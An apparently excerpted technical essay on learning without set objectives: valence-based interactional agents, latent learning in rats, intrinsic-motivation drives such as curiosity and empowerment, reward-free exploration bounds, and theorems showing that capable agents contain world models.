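The computer scientist Olivier Georgeon has designed agents that have preferences about what they do rather than where they end up. The IDEAL Course, an online course on developmental learning, explains the approach in *Interactional motivation in agents and robots*. An interaction combines something the agent tries, which the course calls an experiment, with the result. The designer gives each kind of interaction a valence, a fixed positive or negative number.

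| | Reinforcement learning, as the course presents it | Georgeon's agents |
|---|---|---|
| The cycle starts with | An observation | Something the agent tries |
| The environment responds with | A new observation and a reward | A result, which completes the interaction |
| The designer attaches values to | States of the environment | Kinds of interaction |
| To make an agent that seeks food | Reward states in which it reaches food | Give a positive valence to biting and tasting something good |

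The designer of the biting agent doesn't have to say which things are food. If a new edible plant appears, the agent can learn that it's food by biting it.

The IDEAL Course's *Implementation* gives the simplest version. The program has two possible experiments. Experiment $e_1$ always leads to result $r_1$, and that interaction has valence −1. Experiment $e_2$ always leads to $r_2$, with valence +1. The agent is "pleased" after an interaction whose valence is zero or more, and "pained" otherwise. If it is pained, it switches to the other experiment at the next step. It starts with $e_1$:

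| Step | Mood before | Experiment | Result | Valence | Mood after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None yet | $e_1$ | $r_1$ | −1 | Pained |
| 2 | Pained | $e_2$ | $r_2$ | +1 | Pleased |
| 3 | Pleased | $e_2$ | $r_2$ | +1 | Pleased |
| 4 | Pleased | $e_2$ | $r_2$ | +1 | Pleased |

Every later step repeats step 4. If the valences were swapped, the agent would be pleased at once and would never try $e_2$. If both valences were negative, the agent would alternate forever.

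The environment in this example has no changing state, since the result depends only on the current experiment. The agent therefore has no state of the world to reach, though an observer might well say that it wants $r_2$. The agent also doesn't learn, because the designer stores both interactions and their valences at the start and the program never changes them. Like the thermostat, the program switches after one kind of result and otherwise carries on.

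### Learning from sequences

Georgeon and Sakellariou, in *Designing Environment-Agnostic Agents*, describe agents that learn by remembering sequences of interactions and using them to predict what will follow from each choice. The valence of a sequence is the sum of the valences of the interactions in it.

One agent moves around a grid with walls. It can try to move forward, turn left or right, or touch the square ahead or on either side, and after each action it gets back a single bit. Moving forward is worth 10, turning towards an empty square or touching a wall is worth 0, touching an empty square is worth −1, turning towards a wall is worth −5, and bumping into a wall is worth −10.

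By about step 116 of one run, the agent had learned to handle a corner. It touched the wall on its left, the wall ahead and the empty square on its right, then turned right and moved forward. The valences of these five interactions add up to $0 + 0 - 1 + 0 + 10 = 9$. Touching helps the agent get a higher total, even though no touch has a positive valence. If a wall blocks the way half the time, moving without touching first averages 0 per attempt, while touching first and moving only when the square is empty averages 4.5.

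Because the agents have no assigned task, Georgeon and Sakellariou propose judging them by how their behaviour develops:

| Criterion | What the agent should do | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| Objective hedonism | Get better at enacting interactions with high valence | It learns to avoid walls |
| Hedonistic temperance | Accept a low valence now for a higher one later | It turns and touches to make safer moves |
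| Situational categorisation | Sort situations and act accordingly | It recognises a corner |
| Situational disambiguation | Distinguish situations that feel the same at that moment | It uses recent sequences as well as the latest bit |
| Graceful readaptation | Adjust to new situations without suddenly losing old skills | They give no example |
| Active perception | Act to find out more about the situation | It touches the square ahead before moving |
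| Individuation | Develop different habits in different runs | Agents reach the same kind of target by different routes |

The last example is an agent with two simple eyes. It had positive valences for seeing a target appear, seeing it get closer and reaching it. Some copies of the agent walked past the target and turned back, while others approached it in a staircase pattern. Each copy then kept its own method for new targets.

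These criteria cover things that a single score would miss, but the first, "objective hedonism", is itself a score. It measures whether the agent obtains more valence over time, much as the designer of a reinforcement learner measures whether the learner obtains more reward.

### Several interactions at once

Georgeon later simplified the cycle. In the IDEAL Course's *Introduction to radical interactionism*, the agent begins with an intended interaction and gets back the interaction it actually enacted. Both come from the same set. For example, an agent may intend to feel an object in front of it but instead move and feel nothing. The course calls a match between the two interactions a success and a mismatch a failure.

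*Interacting with Other Agents Without a-priori Knowledge* (Gay, Suro and Jamont, 2025) extends an earlier version in which one attempt can produce several interactions at once. For example, an agent that moves forward may also see many changes. The agent succeeds at an intended interaction $i_t$ if $i_t \in E_t$, where $E_t$ is the set of interactions it enacts. For each interaction, the agent learns a "signature", a function that uses the latest enacted set to predict whether an attempt will succeed. The prediction ranges from −1 (certain failure) to 1 (certain success).

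Valences affect what the agent chooses but aren't quantities for the learning to optimise. The utility of an interaction is

$$u_i = \nu_i + \beta\sum_k \nu_{a_k} f(d_k),$$

where $\nu_i$ is its own valence. The sum covers things that the interaction would bring closer. Each offers some interaction $a_k$ at distance $d_k$, and $f$ gives less weight to distant ones. The number $\beta$ sets how much these later opportunities matter. If eating loses its value because the agent is full, food immediately becomes less attractive, and the agent doesn't have to relearn where the food is.

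The new part of the system predicts how other agents will move. It assumes that they too move towards some things and away from others, and estimates their preferences from their movements. Gay and colleagues demonstrate it with a simulated shark that gets 50 for eating a fish and 2 for moving forward. Without prediction, the shark follows the fish at the same speed and can't catch it until the fish stops at some seaweed. With prediction, the shark heads for a point on the fish's route and eats it at step 6, even though it loses sight of the fish along the way.

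This is a narrow demonstration. The researchers gave the shark signatures from earlier experiments and the fish's preferences. They also used a fixed program in place of the part that learns how objects' relative positions change as the shark moves. An earlier study did test whether an agent could infer preferences, and Gay and colleagues say the agent estimated them accurately.

### Two foragers in a maze

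*Investigating Enactive Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Hadfi, 2018) compared an agent like Georgeon's with a reinforcement learner in a small simulated maze. Each trial lasted 1,000 steps, and twenty units of food appeared every 200 steps.

| Reinforcement learner | Reward | Enactive agent | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food square | +5 | Step forward | +10 |
| Empty square | +0.04 | Failed step | −1 |
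| Obstacle | −9 | Turn left or right | −0.3 |

Hadfi also varied each agent's foresight. The reinforcement learner's foresight was how far away it could consider squares, and the enactive agent's was the longest sequence of interactions it could use. At the shortest setting, the enactive agent scored between 50 and 60 and the reinforcement learner about 20. With more foresight, the reinforcement learner improved but the enactive agent got worse, because long sequences take a long time to carry out and evaluate, and they could trap it in poor areas. Choosing at random half the time helped the enactive agent escape.

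The enactive agent did well at the shortest setting even though none of its valences was for food. It valued walking, and it came across food as it walked. The comparison therefore measures how much food the agent happened to collect, which wasn't something the agent valued. The two kinds of foresight are also hard to compare, since a sequence of ten interactions may include several turns and cover very little ground.

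Hadfi also reports that the enactive agent learned to avoid interactions with negative valence. The evidence is that the number of these interactions varied less between the 15 runs over time, but the average could have stayed high.

### Is a valence just a reward?

Georgeon and Sakellariou acknowledge that one can view their method as learning to maximise a reward over time. They prefer "proclivity", their term for valence, because it suggests doing something for its own sake, whereas "reward" suggests doing it for the outcome.

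Valence differs from rewards that depend on hidden facts about the environment, but reinforcement learning doesn't require such rewards. In Bowling and colleagues' theorem, the reward for a step depends on an action and an observation, and so does valence. An agent that learns to accumulate valence is therefore a reinforcement learner with a particular kind of reward.

According to the course, its agents have no predefined goal because no valence specifies a state of the world to reach. The valences do leave that state unspecified, which is useful when the designer doesn't know what the agent will encounter. But a goal can also be a course of events, such as eating. A positive valence for eating gives the agent something to pursue, even if it leaves open what the agent will eat.

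Calling a match between the intended and enacted interactions a "success" adds another standard, and it doesn't always agree with valence or with accurate prediction. Suppose the shark in Gay and colleagues' simulation gets −5 for hitting an obstacle:

| Intention | Expected to succeed? | What happens | Match | Valence | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | Yes | It moves | Success | +2 | Right |
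| Move | No | It hits a wall | Failure | −5 | Right |
| Collide | Yes | It hits a wall | Success | −5 | Right |
| Move | No | It moves | Success | +2 | Wrong |

In the second row, the shark's model was right even though the attempt failed and hurt. In the last row, the attempt went well but the model was wrong, so the learning rule should correct the model. The match is mainly used to update the model. Nothing makes the shark prefer matches for their own sake. If something did, the shark could satisfy that preference by deliberately swimming into walls and correctly predicting the collisions.

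The systems therefore meet different grades of objective-free learning:

| System | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz's network | No reward | It reduces a prediction error |
| Laflaquière and Hemion's object finder | Close to no quantity optimised | It counts how often transitions hold, but its makers meant it to predict |
| Two-interaction program | None | It doesn't learn |
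| Georgeon and Sakellariou's agents, and Hadfi's | No outside task | They seek valence, which acts as a reward |
| Gay and colleagues' shark | No reward for its model, no outside task for its behaviour | Prediction trains the model, while valence guides the choices |

The shark is the most useful case here because it separates collecting experience from predicting outcomes. Valence influences which experiences the shark collects, but a signature's prediction about whether an attempt will work is right or wrong regardless of how much the shark wants it to work.

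### Beyond small simulations

All these results come from simulations, most of them on small grids. The arm is the most realistic of the space experiments, but its camera never turns and its motors reach any posture instantly. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz say that handling rotation will need more theory, because a sensor that turns far enough ends up facing the way it started, and ordinary straight-line distances can't easily represent a loop. Their network learns the position of its own sensor but not the positions of other objects. To handle more complex systems, the method will have to locate several independent objects and combine the codes of several sensors.

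Georgeon and Sakellariou call their agents' behaviour rudimentary. The agent among walls had trouble in open spaces, and the one with two eyes stopped pursuing a target once a wall hid it. Gay and colleagues' system can keep track of something it no longer sees, but it can detect only what its interactions are sensitive to. The shark has a separate interaction for passing over seaweed, with a valence of zero, because without one it couldn't learn that seaweed attracts fish.

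## Does experience gathered without a task help when a task arrives?

Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz's network learned something like a representation of space, but nobody then gave it a destination to reach. The psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik had tried that second step with rats in 1930. They ran hungry rats through a maze of 14 T-shaped junctions. One group found food at the end from the first day, a second never found any, and a third found food only from day 11 onwards. The experiment lasted 22 days, according to *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction*, a teaching summary.

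The rats that always found food made fewer and fewer errors, or wrong turns into blind alleys, while the other two groups improved much less. But once the third group had found food, its errors fell almost at once to about the level of the rats that had always been fed. The rats couldn't have learned 14 turns from one meal, so they must have learned a good deal about the maze before they had any reason to show it. Psychologists call this latent learning.

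The rats had no food in the maze, but they may have had other rewards. Being taken out at the end may have been rewarding, and so may exploring a new place. The rats that never found food also made somewhat fewer errors as the days passed, so something probably made them favour the correct turns. In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, Jensen (2006) reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and counted it as an error to claim that these experiments show unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement, meaning a consequence that makes a behaviour more likely.

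*Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) describes an experiment by Karn and Munn that helps to separate these explanations. Rats explored an empty maze for five days. For one group, each trial ended at the place where food would later appear. Another group spent as long in the maze, but the experimenters took these rats out from wherever they happened to be. The second group later learned faster than rats with no experience of the maze, though more slowly than the first group. Leaving the maze can't be the whole explanation, because the second group would then have gained nothing, but the rats' interest in a new place still could be.

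Experience can also mislead. Sutherland and Linggard had rats swim to a hidden platform. Rats that had already been on a platform in the wrong part of the pool at first took longer to reach it than rats that had only swum in a different pool. They then learned the correct place and soon became faster than the other group.

### A record of where one tends to go

Menezes and colleagues explain these differences with a program that learns which places tend to follow which. For each place $s$ and action $a$, it estimates how often it will later visit every other place $s'$, counting sooner visits more than later ones:

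$$M(s, s', a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}[s_{t+1} = s'] \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right].$$

The bracket $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 when the program is at $s'$ and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the discount. No reward appears in this formula. When one does turn up, the program can work out the value of each action by multiplying and adding:

$$Q(s, a) = \sum_{s'} M(s, s', a)\,R(s').$$

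Suppose at some junction, turning left has led to 0.6 discounted visits to the end box on average, and turning right to 0.1. If food worth 5 appears in the box, turning left is worth 3 and turning right 0.5. The program still has to find the food, but it doesn't have to relearn the maze.

These numbers depend on how the program moved in the past as well as on the layout. If it seldom went beyond the first corner after turning left, left will have a low number even if the box is just round the second. In the simulations, the programs ran 50 unrewarded trials, then 50 rewarded ones. Like the rats, they learned fastest when their unrewarded trials had ended where the reward would later be. The researchers also had these programs replay the experience of staying in the end box, to imitate the time a real rat spends shut in there. This replay raises the expected visits to the box, so it may account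 for part of the advantage.

### Three kinds of inner reward

A rat explores an empty maze without instructions, but someone has to give a machine a way to choose its movements. The machine can move at random or have an intrinsic motivation. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) sorts such motivations into three families.

**Curiosity** rewards the agent for experiences that its model handles badly. In the simplest version, the agent predicts the features $\phi_{t+1}$ of the next situation, a list of numbers that summarises it, and receives its own error as a reward:

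$$r_t = \left\| \hat{\phi}_{t+1} - \phi_{t+1} \right\|.$$

Sutton told Patel that an agent's reward should include a component for understanding its environment. Curiosity is one way of writing that component down.

**Entropy** rewards the agent for going where it has seldom been. The agent keeps a memory of past situations and measures how far the present one is from the $k$-th most similar:

$$r_t = \left\| \phi_t - \phi_t^{(k)} \right\|.$$

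If a robot can predict exactly what an unvisited corridor looks like, then going there satisfies this drive but not curiosity.

**Competency** rewards the agent for having effects that it can tell apart. The best-known version is empowerment, which Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, writes as

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a \mid s)} I(A; S' \mid S = s), \qquad I(A; S' \mid s) = H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s).$$

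Here $A$ is the action, $S'$ is the next state and $H$ is entropy. The quantity $I$ measures how much the choice of action determines the next state. An agent that can move up, down, left or right from the middle of a grid can reach four different squares, so its empowerment is 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves leave it where it is, so there are only three distinguishable results and its empowerment is about 1.6 bits. If a strong wind determines where it lands regardless of its action, its empowerment is zero.

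Empowerment is hard to calculate in a large world, but Belikov explains a shortcut. Given the situations before and after an action, $s$ and $s'$, a second model predicts which action $a$ the agent took. The reward is $\log q(a \mid s, s') - \log \pi(a \mid s)$, where $q$ is the probability the model gives to the true action and $\pi$ is the probability with which the agent chose it. If the agent picks evenly among four moves and the model always gives the true action a probability of 1, the agent gets 2 bits each time. If the model does no better than chance, the agent gets nothing on average.

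Other methods in this family apply the same idea to longer stretches of behaviour. The agent draws a number, say from 1 to 50, and tries to act so that a classifier can identify the number from the places the agent visits. To succeed, the agent has to develop 50 distinguishable routines, although nobody has said what any of them should achieve.

### Why a curious agent might watch static

The trouble with rewarding surprise is that some things stay surprising forever. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, show exactly where this happens. They consider an ideal predictor whose reward is its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what it then saw. The average surprisal splits into two parts:

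$$\mathbb{E}[-\log p(s_t \mid h_t)] = I(s_t; \theta \mid h_t) + H(s_t \mid h_t, \theta).$$

In this equation, $h_t$ is the history so far and $\theta$ stands for the unknown facts about how the environment works. The first part is what the observation reveals about those facts. The second is the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew all of them.

Suppose a robot is in a room with a button and a television. The button always lights the same lamp, either red or green, and the robot starts with no idea which. The television shows one of 16 pictures, chosen at random each time, and the robot knows this. The first press gives 1 bit of surprisal, all of it information about the button, and later presses give none. Each look at the television gives 4 bits, none of which helps the robot predict later pictures. Ten presses give 1 bit in total and ten looks give 40, so a robot that seeks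 surprisal will keep watching television.

One remedy is to reward learning progress, which is how much better the model would predict an observation after learning from it:

$$r_t = \log \frac{p_{\text{after}}(s_t)}{p_{\text{before}}(s_t)},$$

where $p_{\text{before}}$ and $p_{\text{after}}$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the observation before and after learning from it. The television now pays nothing. But this normally means retraining the model after every observation, which is slow. Elmoznino and colleagues hoped to use a model that adapts to whatever is in its input without any retraining, as chatbots do. They prove that no reward computed from a finite number of such a model's predictions can match the true information gain in every environment. It can be done, approximately and given long enough records, when the effect of an action doesn't depend on the current state.

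Another remedy is to train several predictors and reward the agent when their predictions differ. The predictions differ for a button the agent hasn't tried, but with enough experience of a random picture, they all become the same uncertain forecast.

The television doesn't raise empowerment, because a picture that the robot can't influence adds equally to both entropies and cancels out. Empowerment has a different weakness, which Belikov points out: an agent can stay in a small area that offers plenty of states to switch between. A robot in the middle of an open floor already has 2 bits of empowerment, and looking into the next room won't give it more.

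### Twenty-four drives in one machine

It is hard to say from principles alone which drive gathers the most useful experience. Keller and colleagues compared 24 drives, nine from the curiosity family, four from entropy and eleven from competency, by putting each into the same kind of agent. They built the agent on DreamerV3, a program that learns a world model from stored experience and then trains its behaviour by simulating the next 15 steps in that model.

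The researchers separated the parts of the agent with some care:

- The world model learns from whatever the agent has experienced.
- The exploring policy learns only from the intrinsic reward. The drive affects the world model by deciding what the agent experiences, not by changing how the model learns from it.
- A task policy learns from a separate predictor of task rewards. Neither of these can alter the world model or the exploring policy.

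They also varied how the model summarises what it senses. One version must reconstruct the current observation from its summary, and another must predict an encoded form of the next observation. A third must match its summary to an encoding of the current observation, with different parts of the summary carrying different information.

After the exploration, the researchers tested the task policy before the agent had gathered any experience for the sake of the task. They call this zero-shot control. The term could mislead, because the task policy had already learned what to aim for from task rewards that the agent happened to earn and record while exploring.

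On 25 simulated control tasks, agents explored for a million steps using readings from their joints. Many of the drives led to scores as high as those of agents trained on the task throughout. Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting, was much harder. Some of its achievements, such as making a stone pickaxe, depend on earlier ones. After five million steps, the best combination of drive and model reached 51% of the score of an agent trained on the task.

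### Did the drive matter?

Keller and colleagues included an agent that moved at random, which was the closest the study came to having no objective, though the agent's world model still learned by reducing errors. Many entropy and competency drives did better than random movement on the control tasks, but many of these gave no advantage over it in Craftax. Curiosity drives were the strongest family in both settings.

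This contrast makes sense because a body moving at random still passes through many of the positions that matter for moving, whereas random actions in Craftax seldom produce a pickaxe. Survival also helps an agent in Craftax, and a curious agent has some incentive to survive even without a reward for survival itself. DreamerV3 weights later rewards by the predicted probability that the episode will continue, so an agent that dies loses the rewards it could have earned from future surprises.

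In the next test, the researchers let the agent practise the task. They kept the world model and the stored experience but replaced the task policy with a fresh one. The table shows the average gain over starting from scratch, as a percentage of the score of an agent trained on the task. It covers nine settings, which combine the three kinds of model with three environments: a walking figure sensed through its joints, the same figure seen through a camera, and Craftax.

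| Drive | Family | What it rewards | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proto-RL | Entropy | Distance from remembered situations, with features learned from experience | +25.8% |
| Never Give Up | Curiosity | Recent novelty multiplied by long-term novelty | +23.8% |
| RND | Curiosity | Error in predicting the output of a fixed random network | +20.1% |
| Disagreement | Curiosity | Differences among five predictors | +19.8% |
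| Vanilla Curiosity | Curiosity | Plain prediction error | +17.7% |
| ICM | Curiosity | Prediction error in specially learned features | +12.8% |
| C-TeC | Curiosity | Distance between the present and a sampled future state | +0.8% |
| A variant of APT | Entropy | Distance from remembered situations, with a different way of learning features | −1.7% |

Proto-RL and the APT variant come from the same family and reward nearly the same thing, yet they are at opposite ends of the table, so the results don't support a general rule that curiosity beats entropy. How an agent compares situations can matter more than which family its drive belongs to, though the researchers warn that the methods differ in too many ways to say which detail is responsible. Plain prediction error did well, but it would be expected to on tasks with little lasting randomness, so the result doesn't refute the objection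 about the television.

Never Give Up had the best result in Craftax. After five million steps of exploration and 500,000 steps of practice on the task, it scored 15.8. An agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 after the same amount of practice, and would have needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. Never Give Up therefore needed about a sixth as much practice, a saving of about 2.6 million steps, but it took more steps in total because of the exploration. Exploring first would save steps overall if it helped as much with a second task.

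Reusing a model can also fail. In tests of 24 exploration drives, a robot arm explored a simulated kitchen and then attempted six tasks. With one drive, it succeeded at the microwave task every time. No drive enabled it to open the hinged cabinet, and it succeeded at the bottom burner task only with Proto-RL, in 20% of attempts.

### Practising in imagination

A pretrained world model lets an agent train on a task without acting in the real environment. Keller and colleagues gave the task policy 5,000, 50,000 or 500,000 updates inside the frozen model before it practiced in the real environment. When the agent controlled a walking figure using camera images, more updates improved both its first real attempt and its later learning.

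In Craftax, increasing the number of updates from 5,000 to 50,000 improved the agent's first attempt but made it worse at learning from real practice afterwards. Increasing the number to 500,000 didn't improve the first attempt any further and made the later learning much worse.

The researchers suggest that the model may represent familiar situations well but the steps needed for further progress badly. An agent that practises with such a model may become very good at what the model covers, then be slow to try what it leaves out. Similarly, on the island, an agent that had wrongly ruled out jumping never learned to climb.

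### Preparing for any reward at all

None of these drives comes with a promise that the experience will be enough. Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that such a promise is possible in a small enough world. Their agent first explores with no reward function. Somebody then reveals one, or any number of them, and the agent must find a good policy for each without exploring further. If there are $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps in an episode, it is enough to explore for a number of episodes on the order of

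$$\frac{S^2 A \cdot \text{poly}(H)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

leaving out logarithms. Here $\text{poly}(H)$ is a fixed power of $H$ and $\varepsilon$ is how far the agent's average total reward may fall short of the best possible. Doubling the number of states multiplies the requirement by four, and so does halving the permitted shortfall. They also proved that no method can do much better as the number of states grows.

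The $S^2A$ term arises because the agent has to learn, for every state and action, how likely each of the $S$ states is to come next. An agent that knows its reward in advance can ignore much of this, and the amount of experience it needs grows roughly with $SA$. Not knowing the task therefore increases the experience needed by up to a factor of $S$.

To explore, the agent takes each state in turn, gives itself a reward of 1 for reaching it, and learns a policy for getting there. It then collects data by following these policies and trying random actions when it arrives. Suppose a corridor has ten doors with two handles each, and the wrong handle sends the agent back to the start. An agent that chooses handles at random gets through all ten doors once in 1,024 attempts on average. An agent that practises reaching the second door, then the third, gets to the end much sooner. The agent has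 no outside task, but it gives itself a goal for every place it might need to go, so its learning is objective-free only in a very weak sense.

The proof also assumes that there are finitely many states, that the agent always knows which one it is in, and that the environment works the same way after the reward arrives. A robot with a camera meets none of these conditions exactly, and treating each possible image as a separate state would make $S^2$ enormous.

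### A robot that gets its goal last

For robots, researchers have had to rely on models that generalise. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained two models without a reward. They trained the first on more than a million hours of internet video, hiding parts of each clip and having the model predict an encoded version of what was missing. They then trained the second on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm to predict how the encoded scene will change when the arm moves in a given way.

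A person gives the robot a goal only when it has to act, by supplying a picture of the result they want. The program searches for movements whose predicted outcome, in encoded form, is close to the encoded picture. It makes the first movement, looks again and repeats the search. In two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data, the arm reached a target position every time. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a program trained by imitating demonstrations, succeeded in 15% of attempts with the cup and 10% with the box.

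That is good evidence, from a real machine, that a program can learn a useful world model without rewards and be given goals later. It is weaker evidence about experience without goals, because people had steered the arm in the training recordings, generally to get something done. The data therefore contained many purposeful reaches and grasps that random movement would rarely produce. In the longer tasks, the experimenters also supplied pictures of intermediate stages, such as the arm holding the cup, so the program had much less planning to do.

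Keller and colleagues' agents had no such demonstrations and had to find the useful movements themselves, so the choice of drive mattered a great deal. A model needs well-chosen experience more than it needs a reward. Either a drive or people with their own purposes can select that experience.

### Useful by what standard?

Nearly all of these studies measure the value of experience by how well the agent later does at a task. Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, object that such tests measure what engineers want from artificial agents and don't show whether a drive resembles anything in animals. They gave 20 drives to a simulated fruit fly that could walk forward, turn, stop or groom itself, and trained it with no outside reward. They then compared the simulated fly with recordings of real flies walking on a ball in the dark. In the real flies,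 activity in one part of the brain weakly predicts the direction of a turn 8 to 15 seconds before it happens.

DIAYN, a competency method that develops numbered routines, best matched both the behaviour and the brain activity. Its routines varied in their preference for left or right turns, much as individual flies do. But many competency drives prepared an agent for Craftax no better than random movement did, so the choice of drive depends on whether the aim is to play the game well or to model a fly.

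Neither standard measures how well the agent understands its surroundings. Scoring the world model's predictions would avoid using tasks, but the average score would depend on which situations the test included. If one model predicts walking accurately and falling badly, and another does the reverse, the first will score higher on a test made up mostly of walking but lower on one made up mostly of falls. Whether each prediction is right doesn't depend on what anyone wants, but someone has to decide how much each one should count.

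## Which kinds of understanding depend on having goals?

Anyone who scores a world model must decide how much each prediction counts, and that decision depends partly on what they think understanding is. People use "understanding" to mean at least four things. A robot facing a door that sticks could have some of them and lack the others.

| Sense | The robot and the door | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | It forecasts whether the door will open | Ask for a forecast and compare it with what happens |
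| Intervention | It knows what its own push would change | Compare its forecasts for pushing and waiting with the results of pushing at random moments |
| Transfer | It uses what it knows about the door in a new situation | Set a new task and allow no practice |
| Significance | A stuck door matters to it, or it recognises a mistake by its own standard | Let something go wrong without telling it, and see whether it treats the result as a failure |

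Only the test for transfer involves giving the system a goal, so transfer is the natural place to look for a link between goals and understanding.

### How a choice reveals a probability

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals contains a world model. By this they mean an estimate, with limited error, of the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, for every such combination. They make these assumptions:

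- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its probabilities never change.
- Some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.
- The agent always knows the present state, and the history and the goal fix its choice without any randomness.

A goal is a condition to meet now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form sequences, and an agent may have a choice of sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal is the number of stages in its longest sequence.

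Suppose that for every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each probability, with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

To see how choices can contain this information, suppose the door opens on 70% of pushes and swings shut after each opening. A tester who doesn't know this rate asks the robot to press a green or a red button and then push the door ten times. The robot succeeds if it presses green and the door opens at most $k$ times, or if it presses red and the door opens more than $k$ times.

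| $k$ | Chance of success with green | Chance of success with red | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Red |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Green |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Green |

A robot that always makes the better choice switches to green at $k = 7$. The tester subtracts a half, divides by ten and gets an estimate of 0.65. Any true probability between about 0.65 and 0.74 would produce the same switch, so the tester can't narrow it down further with ten pushes. A robot whose chance of success may be as low as half the best possible could switch at 6, 7 or 8. A constant response could count as a model in Conant and Ashby's theorem, but it fails this test because the better button changes with $k$.

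More pushes can make up for poor performance. The bound on the error is 0.046 for a robot that succeeds as often as it could with 100 pushes, and it is the same for one that succeeds only a tenth as often as it could with 1,000. Rare events are harder to detect. With ten pushes, any probability below about 0.067 leads to the same choices as zero, so the robot could perform perfectly while believing that such a door never opens.

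The agent's policy contains the information, but Richens and colleagues don't claim that the agent plans with it or knows these probabilities in any deeper sense.

### Random steps first, goals later

The experimenters tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Each agent first took between 500 and 10,000 random steps and built a model from the results. The experimenters set goals only after this, and the agent pursued them by planning with its model. The procedure had to estimate the transition probabilities from the agent's choices, without access to the model.

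| Random steps | Mean error, goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 100 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

More experience helped throughout, but deeper goals soon stopped helping, presumably because the remaining error was in the agent's own model and questioning the agent couldn't reveal what it hadn't learned.

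All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The procedure still worked because their average shortfall was small. But these agents planned with explicit models, so the experiment shows that the procedure can find a model known to be there. That is weaker evidence about agents built without one.

An agent that looks only one step ahead can succeed while knowing much less. Suppose the robot can push or pull, and its goal is for the door to be open at the next step. It only has to know which action is more likely to work. If both are equally likely to work, either choice is optimal, whether they work 90% or 10% of the time. Richens and colleagues use this kind of case to prove that the choices of an agent that is perfect at one-step goals put no limit on the transition probabilities. The agent's success therefore isn't evidence that it has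 a model, although it may have one.

### Agents that gamble and can't see everything

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, as long as $\delta$ is below one half. If $\delta$ is 0.2, the robot must press red at least 57% of the time when $k$ is 6. When $k$ is 7, the two chances are too close to force it to prefer green. The switch from red to green is less sharp, but the robot's choices still contain information about the door.

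*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires agents to perform well only on average. Suppose a robot chooses between two buttons, one that succeeds 75% of the time and one that succeeds 25% of the time. If its success rate is 10% below the best possible, it must be pressing the worse button 15% of the time, because $0.85 \times 0.75 + 0.15 \times 0.25 = 0.675$, which is 90% of 0.75. When the two chances are nearly equal, pressing the worse button barely lowers the success rate, so good performance is weak evidence that the robot knows which button is better.

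Cifuentes also covers environments that the agent sees only in part. Nayebi explains that these are difficult because different hidden workings can produce the same observable behaviour on every goal up to a given depth. Competence therefore needn't reveal the hidden probabilities, but it does require memory. If two identical corridors lead to different doors, and a goal depends on which door is ahead, the robot has to remember which way it turned.

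Nayebi proves a further limit on what competence shows about intervention. Even perfect knowledge of what each action would bring about doesn't, in general, settle what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose that in each of two buildings, pushing and pulling both open a door half the time, and whatever decides this resets after every attempt. In the first building, the latch is either free or jammed, so both actions would work or neither would. In the second, the door is free to swing either inwards or outwards, so exactly one would work. If a push fails, pulling would have failed too in the first building but would have worked in the second.

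### Which parts of the model have to be accurate?

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu et al., 2026) objects that no realistic agent is competent at every goal. It proves that if an agent chooses by the present state and the goal alone, and isn't optimal, then for any $\delta$ below 1 there is a goal deep enough that the agent's shortfall exceeds $\delta$. Small shortfalls can compound. For example, an agent that does 95% as well as possible at each of 50 successive stages succeeds about 8% as often as an optimal agent would.

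They therefore attach the guarantee to single transitions. In their version of the test, the robot chooses between getting exactly $r$ openings in $n$ pushes and getting exactly $r + 1$. The second is more likely when

$$P > \frac{r+1}{n+1},$$

so the robot's switching point places $P$ between two marks on a scale with $n + 1$ equal divisions. With ten pushes, our robot switches at $r = 7$, and the estimate is $7.5/11 = 0.68$. If the agent performs within $\delta$ of the best on these goals, and $\delta$ is below one half, the error for that transition is at most

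$$\frac{1}{1-2\delta}\left(\frac{1}{2(n+1)} + \delta P(1-P)\right).$$

In one comparison at a depth of 100, this bound was 0.67%, while the 2025 bound was 5.31%.

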